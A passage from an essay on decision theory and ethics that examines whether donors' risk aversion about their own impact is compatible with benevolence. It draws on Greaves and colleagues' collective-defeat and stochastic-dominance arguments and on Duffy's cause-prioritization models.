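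The first response has a price. Greaves and colleagues otherwise leave room for benevolent people to be averse to risk in how the world goes, and someone who takes this route may have to give that up. The amendment costs less, and the proof above gives it some independent support. Two people with Hong's preferences would be safe from strong collective defeat, as would two people with Liu's, so the trouble lies in the mixture. Two people with Rio's preferences are not safe. Greaves and colleagues make a similar point when they say that Hong and Liu merely fail to coordinate their degrees of risk aversion, while Rio and Renzo could not coordinate without changing the character of what they want. (The working paper has "Liu and Hong" in that last remark too, apparently by mistake.)

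Greaves raises a different doubt in her talk. Things would go better if both agents acted differently, but neither agent can make that happen alone. Rio controls only Rio's choice, so perhaps the joint result is no evidence about Rio's benevolence. Greaves responds by moving on to the stochastic dominance argument, which involves only one agent.

The doubt has some force against the result that actually occurs. If x is 0.1 and Rio is sure that Renzo will play Safe, a benevolent person who values the total by its square root would also play Safe. But Rio would play Safe even if Renzo were certain to play Risky. In that case, at x = 0.5, Rio alone could make the total a certain 4, but instead leaves it at 1.5 or 5.5, which is lower on average and more spread out. Nobody who is neutral or averse to risk in the total would do that. Rio's choice doesn't violate stochastic dominance, since 5.5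 is more than 4, but the failing is Rio's alone.

Greaves and colleagues also defend the premise by asking why benevolence counts as a virtue. They think it is a virtue because people who have it tend to make things go better under normal conditions, and that this should hold when many people have it at once. Perfectly anticorrelated projects may not count as normal conditions, but a similar loss occurs without them. Suppose a hundred donors choose between Safe and Risky at x = 0.5, with a separate coin toss for each Risky project. If they all choose Safe, they do 150 lives' worth of good. If they all choose Risky, they save 200 lives on average and have a better than 99% chance of saving more than 150. This isn't strong collective defeat, because all hundred projects might fail, but a trait that regularly leads to the loss of so many lives is a poor candidate for benevolence.

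Greaves and colleagues regard the argument as sound but do not call it conclusive. Someone could hold that benevolence is compatible with collective defeat, even when the agents could easily avoid it. They find that position unattractive, and present the argument as an additional reason alongside the violation of stochastic dominance.

### Whose difference, and over how long?

Rio and Renzo could avoid the loss by being averse to risk in the difference they make *together*. (Risky, Risky) would then be both their least risky option and their best. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat cannot occur within a group whose members all think this way. This follows from the proof above, because the members of such a group again share a common ranking.

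Suppose four friends each choose from the same five options, and the world is equally likely to be in any of four states. One option saves 1 life in every state. Each of the others saves 5 lives in one state and none in the other three, with a different state for each option. If each friend values the difference she makes as the square root of the number of lives she saves, the safe option is worth 1 to her and each risky option has an expected value of ¼√5, or about 0.56. All four therefore choose the safe option and save 4 lives in total. If each had chosen a different risky option, exactly one would have succeeded, and they would have saved 5 lives for certain.

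If someone advising all four friends were risk-averse about how much good the advice did, they would tell each friend to take a different long shot. None of the friends would want to follow that advice.

The same problem arises for one person over time. Suppose she faces this choice on four successive days, with the state fixed at the start and hidden until the end. If she considers each day separately, she takes the sure option every time and saves 4 people. If she considers the four days together, she takes a different long shot each day and saves 5. If she plans the four days together but on the last morning counts only what is still to come, she switches to the sure option. She then has a three-quarters chance of saving 6 people and a one-quarter chance of saving 1, for an average of 4.75.

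It is hard to find a principled reason for measuring the difference made in a day rather than a lifetime, or by one's friends rather than by everybody. Greaves and colleagues suspect that the search for the right group leads away from difference-making and back to ordinary benevolence, though they do not work this out. Enlarging the group does not lead all the way back, because even the joint difference made by everyone leaves out how good the world would have been if nobody had acted, and that can depend on chance. Suppose that doing nothing would leave the world with a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Humanity could then face Swap and sweeten as a single agent, and would prefer the dominated option for the same reason as a lone donor.

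### When the probabilities are unknown

People can also dislike not knowing the probabilities, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Somchai wins $100 if he draws a particular colour. Many people in his position would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins. Expected utility theory seems unable to account for this preference, since it would have to treat red and black as each having a less than even chance in the second urn.

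Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes gives donors another reason to diversify and to avoid work on extinction risk. Catalina can improve her country's welfare after an election in proportion to how well she knows the winning party, but nobody has a firm idea who will win. By befriending both parties, she can make sure that she contributes the same amount whoever wins. Researchers can't run trials of preventing extinction as they can of a health programme, so a donor who has to put a probability on success may feel, as Greaves says in her talk, that "I'm making a number up".

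As with risk, both lines of thought depend on the donor caring about her own contribution. If Catalina disliked ambiguity in how well the country does, she would tend to befriend only the party whose victory would otherwise be worse for the country. The probability of extinction is also already very unclear, and there is no particular reason to think that a donation to reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous rather than less.

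Greaves and colleagues model ambiguity aversion by giving the agent a set of probability functions instead of a single one. She works out an option's expected value under each, and scores the option at

α × (the lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (the highest expected value).

An α above one half makes her ambiguity-averse. (Buchak puts α on the highest value, so there an ambiguity-averse agent has an α below one half.)

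Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of the two urns, and someone draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives.

Suppose x is 0.5 and both women put the chance of black in the unknown urn anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on the known urn is worth 5 lives. A bet on the unknown urn is worth between 4.2 and 6.3, so it scores 6.3 − 2.1α, which is below 5 when α is above about 0.62. With such an α, each woman bets on the known urn whatever the other does. Exactly one of them wins, and they save 10 lives. If both had bet on the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done 10.5 lives' worth of good for certain. This is strong collective defeat again, with a shared set of probabilities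 instead of a shared distribution.

Aversion to ambiguity in the total does not have this effect. If Rochana bets on the unknown urn, Bussaba can bet on it too, which makes the total certain to be 10.5. If Bussaba bets on the known urn instead, the expected total lies between 9.2 and 11.3, which scores lower for any α above about 0.38. So it is an equilibrium for both to bet on the unknown urn.

The stochastic dominance argument does not carry over to ambiguity aversion. Under any one probability function, expected difference ranks the options as expected goodness does. So if B stochastically dominates A under every function in the set, B also makes the larger expected difference under every function. B's lowest and highest expected differences are then both higher than A's, so the agent prefers B whatever her α. In Swap and sweeten, where the coin is fair, she compares 10 with 10 + x/2 and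 chooses B. Greaves concludes that difference-making ambiguity aversion may be "on better ground" than its counterpart for risk.

That advantage depends on requiring dominance under every function separately. Suppose a ball from the unknown urn replaces the coin in Swap and sweeten, with black for heads and x = 0.5. B no longer dominates A under every function, because if black has a 60% chance, A is more likely to bring the world to 20. But the expected goodness of the world ranges from 14 to 16 under A and from 14.2 to 16.3 under B, so anyone who applies the α rule to the world prefers B at every α. An agent is certain to make a difference of 10 under A, while the expected difference she makes under B ranges from 8.2 to 12.3. If she applies the rule to the difference she makes, she therefore prefers A once α is above about 0.56.

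## Can the preference be justified on other grounds?

A preference can fail to be benevolent without being wrong, and Greaves and colleagues do not call difference-making risk aversion wrong in itself. But they say that benevolence is often the most important moral consideration, and that departing from it can be wrong when it is. So a donor who wants to keep her difference-making risk aversion needs another reason for it, one strong enough to weigh against the good she gives up.

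### A meaningful life

Many people still find the preference appealing after they understand the arguments against it. Greaves and colleagues suspect that these people want their own lives to mean something. A donor whose bednets save hundreds of children from dying young has done something significant with her life. If she gives to extinction prevention instead, the same sacrifice may achieve nothing. Anyone who finds meaning in her own contribution will naturally be risk-averse about it. Greaves and colleagues offer this as an account of many donors, not all. Some don't believe that extinction work has the higher expected value, and others may feel that compassion or justice demands health aid more strongly.

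In her talk, Greaves says that such a wish isn't necessarily "morally odious" unless benevolence is all there is to morality. But she and her co-authors doubt that it is coherent in the people who usually have it. These people want to lead meaningful lives, and they think benevolence would give their lives meaning. Once they learn that their aversion to risk works against benevolence, they can hardly keep believing that acting on that aversion gives their lives more meaning than real benevolence would.

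That charge applies only to people who seek meaning through benevolence. Someone who just wants to have achieved something, as an architect wants to have designed a lasting building, has no inconsistent beliefs. She only has to stop describing her giving as an attempt to do the most good. The economist Brian Duncan, whom Greaves and colleagues quote, calls such a donor an "impact philanthropist", who "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves".

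Caution can also help a donor stay motivated. Suppose a safe charity does 10 units of good a year, while a long shot has a 10% chance each year of doing 120, or 12 on average. A donor would support the safe charity for thirty years, doing 300 units of good. If she backed the long shot, she would stop giving after five years in a row without a success, so she would last just under seven years on average and do about 83 units. She should choose the safe charity, and a benevolent adviser who knew her would tell her to. This justifies cautious behaviour in someone who gets discouraged, but it gives her no reason to value her own contribution for its own sake.

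### Jim's reason not to shoot

Moral reasons can compete with benevolence without being presented as a form of it. In Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself; otherwise all twenty will die. Most philosophers who discuss the case think Jim should shoot, but non-consequentialists usually hold that he also has very strong moral reasons not to. Greaves and colleagues see less room for a similar defence of difference-making preferences, because people often intend those preferences to be benevolent, whereas nobody presents Jim's reluctance that way.

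This contrast is about what people intend, so it doesn't rule out a competing reason. Jim's reason is also agent-relative, since he wants not to be a killer himself even if more people die as a result. But the person he would shoot has an obvious complaint against him. It is harder to find anyone with a matching complaint against Evie, the donor choosing between extinction work and global health. If she funds the long shot, the people the health charity would have treated can complain that she didn't help them, but they have no particular interest in whether her money achieved something elsewhere. Concern for them is a reason of compassion or justice, and it doesn't require her to care about risk in her own contribution.

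### What a donor can know

A more practical defence appeals to the limits of what a donor can know. She can make an educated guess at what her gift to a malaria charity will achieve, but she has no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Perhaps she should therefore focus on her own effects as a rule of thumb for making the world better, much as a utilitarian may advise people to look after their own families because they know best what their families need.

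Her ignorance of the total is a good reason to leave it out of the calculation, but it doesn't support risk aversion. She could instead maximise the expected difference she makes, which also requires no estimate of the total and ranks her options exactly as expected goodness does. Ignorance of the background also counts against caution, because when she is uncertain enough about it, the option with the higher expected value often becomes stochastically dominant. She could check for dominance before applying her rule, but that requires the kind of knowledge about the background that she was trying to do without.

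The same ignorance may support Evie's choice in another way. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside consequences about which the agent is clueless. In their "top-down" version, the agent does what is best for the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom she is not clueless. They argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. Evie could then fund the health charity without caring who does the good. One drawback is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, although Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension to sequences of choices keeps anyone from exploiting this.

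Their "bottom-up" version also violates statewise dominance. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, an essay posted to a forum in August 2026, defends it anyway. In a case with three people, option B yields an expected total welfare of 20 under every admissible probability, against 11 for option A, and B statewise dominates A. But person 1 is worse off under B in both states, and the bottom-up rule selects A for that reason. Difference-making risk aversion satisfies statewise dominance when one agent acts alone, so anyone who defends Evie by the bottom-up route gives up a principle that her own preference satisfies in that setting.

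### Futile gifts by other people

People also object when someone else takes a gamble that will probably achieve nothing. Suppose Jane, a major philanthropist, moves millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. She puts the probability that the insects are sentient at 1%, but so many of them would benefit that the expected value is higher. An observer may protest that there is a 99% chance Jane has wasted the money. The observer's own life gains no meaning from Jane's giving, so the objection doesn't look self-regarding.

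Ordinary risk aversion about outcomes doesn't explain the protest either. If the insects are sentient, the farms contain an enormous amount of suffering. Jane's money does good only if they are sentient, which is also the case where the world is worse, so someone afraid of bad outcomes would have extra reason to approve. The observer might just be siding with the children who lose their food. If not, people seem to care about futility in general, which the appeal to personal meaning doesn't explain.

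That answers the suspicion of egoism, but the stochastic dominance argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on whose contribution is at stake. Suppose an onlooker watches someone else face Swap and sweeten, and hopes they pick A because A is sure to make a difference. The onlooker is hoping for worse prospects for the world. The same goes for caring about the efforts of humanity as a whole, since a group can face that choice too.

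### Being the one who caused it

Many people think that the actual results of an act affect its moral worth. Two people drive home drunk and run the same risk of killing someone. One of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road, and most people judge that driver more harshly. If this also holds for good results, a donor whose gift saves lives has done something more worthwhile than a donor whose equally reasonable gift saves no one. It would then make sense to avoid gambles that will probably leave one with no such achievement.

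But judgements about the drivers concern blame after the event, and it isn't clear that they give anyone a reason to act beforehand. A driver should stay sober because a child might die, not because she might be the unlucky driver. This defence also seems to justify the bystander at the pond who jumps in ahead of a better rescuer. One repair is to give credit only to people who raised the chance of the good result, which excludes the bystander. Another is to value someone making the difference, whoever it is, but then the donor has no special reason to care about her own part.

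Suppose that causing good has value of its own, as one reason among several. A donor might add the square root of her own difference to the goodness of the world. In Swap and sweeten, A scores 15 + √10, or about 18.16, and B scores 15 + x/2 + ½√(20 + x). She prefers A only if x is below about 1.67, whereas someone who cared only about the square root would prefer A whenever x was below 20. This donor resembles Jim. She admits that she is trading away some of the world's good for something else she values, and nothing in the paper shows that she must be wrong to.

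### Things getting better

Improvement might also be valuable in itself. Many people think a life that starts in misery and gets steadily better is better than one that starts happily and declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. If the same is true of the world, its value depends partly on whether it is improving or declining, and a benevolent person should care about that too.

But an improvement over time is different from an improvement on what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Suppose the world in Swap and sweeten stands at 5 before the coin is flipped. Under A it then rises by 15 on heads and 5 on tails, and under B by 5 on heads and 15 + x on tails. B still offers the better chances, however much extra value one gives to a rise. The idea changes how good outcomes are, and the change is the same for every agent, so a benevolent agent would use the revised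 values. It supports caring about one's own contribution only if an improvement counts for more when one has made it oneself, and the example of the two lives gives no reason to think that.

### Why measure from doing nothing?

A consequentialist has reason to reject the "do nothing" baseline that Greaves and colleagues grant. If only consequences matter, it is irrelevant whether an option counts as action or inaction, yet difference-making risk aversion compares every option with inaction.

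The comparison can also lead to paralysis. Suppose that small, unforeseeable effects decide a storm's path, as if by the toss of a fair coin. If the agent does nothing, the storm hits a town on heads, and if she acts, it hits on tails. The damage is 1 unit either way. Both options carry the same risk of damage, but acting makes a difference of +1 or −1, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. If she values a difference d at 1 − e<sup>−d</sup>, she does nothing even when acting would also do further good on heads, however much good that is. Almost any action might shift a storm somewhere. Health charities' effects on the far future are also very uncertain, so the preference could turn donors against the gifts it was supposed to favour.

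The preference can also favour existing plans. Suppose a foundation runs a programme that has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 80 units of harm, and could instead fund one that does 10 units of good for certain. A risk-averse person in charge of the foundation would choose the certain 10. But if she were an outsider deciding whether to persuade the foundation to switch, her baseline would be the programme it already runs. Persuading it would make a difference of −90 or +90 with equal probability, so she would not try. The same reasoning would discourage her from changing a standing order to a charity.

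### Repairs and what they cost

One way to avoid these results is to line up each option's outcomes by value before subtracting, with worst against worst and best against best. If Q<sub>A</sub>(p) is the level of goodness at the p-th quantile of option A, and Q<sub>0</sub>(p) is the corresponding level for doing nothing, the agent maximises

∫ u(Q<sub>A</sub>(p) − Q<sub>0</sub>(p)) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

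The storms now cancel out. In Swap and sweeten, A makes sorted differences of 10 and 10, while B makes 10 and 10 + x, so the agent chooses B. She will never choose a stochastically dominated option. But B is credited with a difference of 10 in its worse outcome, although it actually contributes nothing if the coin lands heads. The sorting also depends on the welfare of people whom none of her options affect, and uncertainty about their welfare can push her towards the long shots she wanted to avoid. If she leaves those people out, she may again choose a stochastically dominated option.

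Another repair replaces the risk-averse curve with an S-shaped one, such as the arctangent, which flattens out for large harms as well as large benefits. A gain of 1 and a loss of 1 then cancel, and the agent is no longer paralysed. This does not help with Swap and sweeten. If she values a difference d at arctan(d/10), A scores π/4 and B scores half of a number below π/2, so she prefers A however large x is. She also becomes risk-seeking about harm, and would rather take an even chance of doing 20 units of harm than do 10 for certain.

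She could also drop the fixed baseline and compare options directly, but Greaves and colleagues mention in a note that this leads to cycles. For example, if three cases are equally likely, option A might yield 1, 2 and 3 in them, B 2, 3 and 1, and C 3, 1 and 2. Choosing A instead of B loses 1 in two cases and gains 2 in the other, while choosing B instead of A gains 1 in two cases and loses 2 in the other. With u(d) = 1 − e<sup>−d</sup>, the average scores are about −0.86 for A and −1.71 for B, so she prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A.

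Adding up each option's advantages over all the others removes the cycle and leaves all three options tied. But A beats B if C is unavailable, and B beats A if C comes in two trivially different versions, such as pressing a button with the left hand or the right. The method therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Using either the option with the highest expected value or a random choice among the options as the baseline can also violate this principle.

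Treating every option as a baseline may reverse the caution that motivated the view. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving ten, so that both options save one life on average. The gamble scores about −1.4 when measured from the certain option, because it usually saves one fewer life. The certain option scores about −810 when measured from the gamble, because it has a 10% chance of saving nine fewer. The agent therefore takes the gamble.

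### Effects on the ranking of causes

Laura Duffy built formal models of these attitudes and applied them to actual causes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), a report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. In two of her models, a project against catastrophe makes a difference only if it averts one that would otherwise have happened. The "risk-weighted" model adapts Buchak's rule to the difference made, and the "stakes-weighted" model gives bad results extra weight in proportion to their size. In a third model, any reduction in the probability of a catastrophe counts as a difference, but uncertainty about the size of the reduction counts against the project. For comparison, Duffy also applied Buchak's rule to the state of the world.

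The scores below give value per $1000 in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1000 units of value, and −5 means a result worse than −100,000, which is worse than doing nothing. Units differ between models, so the scores are best compared down a column. Both catastrophe projects in the table have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Risk-weighted difference | Stakes-weighted difference | Reduced probability, high ambiguity aversion | Risk-weighted world |
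|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe prevention, riskier | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Catastrophe prevention, safer | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier catastrophe project ranks first if the donor is neutral about risk or averse to risk in the state of the world, but last in all three models of aversion to risk in the difference she makes. Mild aversion of this last kind is enough to produce such a change. A risk-neutral donor would give up a certain rescue of 10 people for anything better than a 1% chance of saving 1000. Under the risk-weighted model, a donor who insists on at least a 3% chance would reject every catastrophe project that Duffy considered.

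Cage-free campaigns, however, do more than ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets in nearly all the models and at nearly all levels of aversion. This is partly because Duffy assumes that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and can suffer a good deal. With much lower estimates of how much hens can suffer, the gap shrinks to less than tenfold. The shrimp project is hypothetical, and many of the other inputs are guesses. Rethink Priorities also counts only first-order effects, so it leaves out the distant side effects that could paralyse a risk-averse donor.

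The safer catastrophe project scores −3 in the risk-weighted difference model but 4, the highest score in its column, in the model that counts reduced probabilities. The models differ in how they treat uncertainty, and also in what counts as the donor's achievement if she makes a disaster less likely but it would not have happened anyway. Someone who funds health because she wants to be sure of making a difference therefore has to decide whether lowering a risk counts as making a difference.
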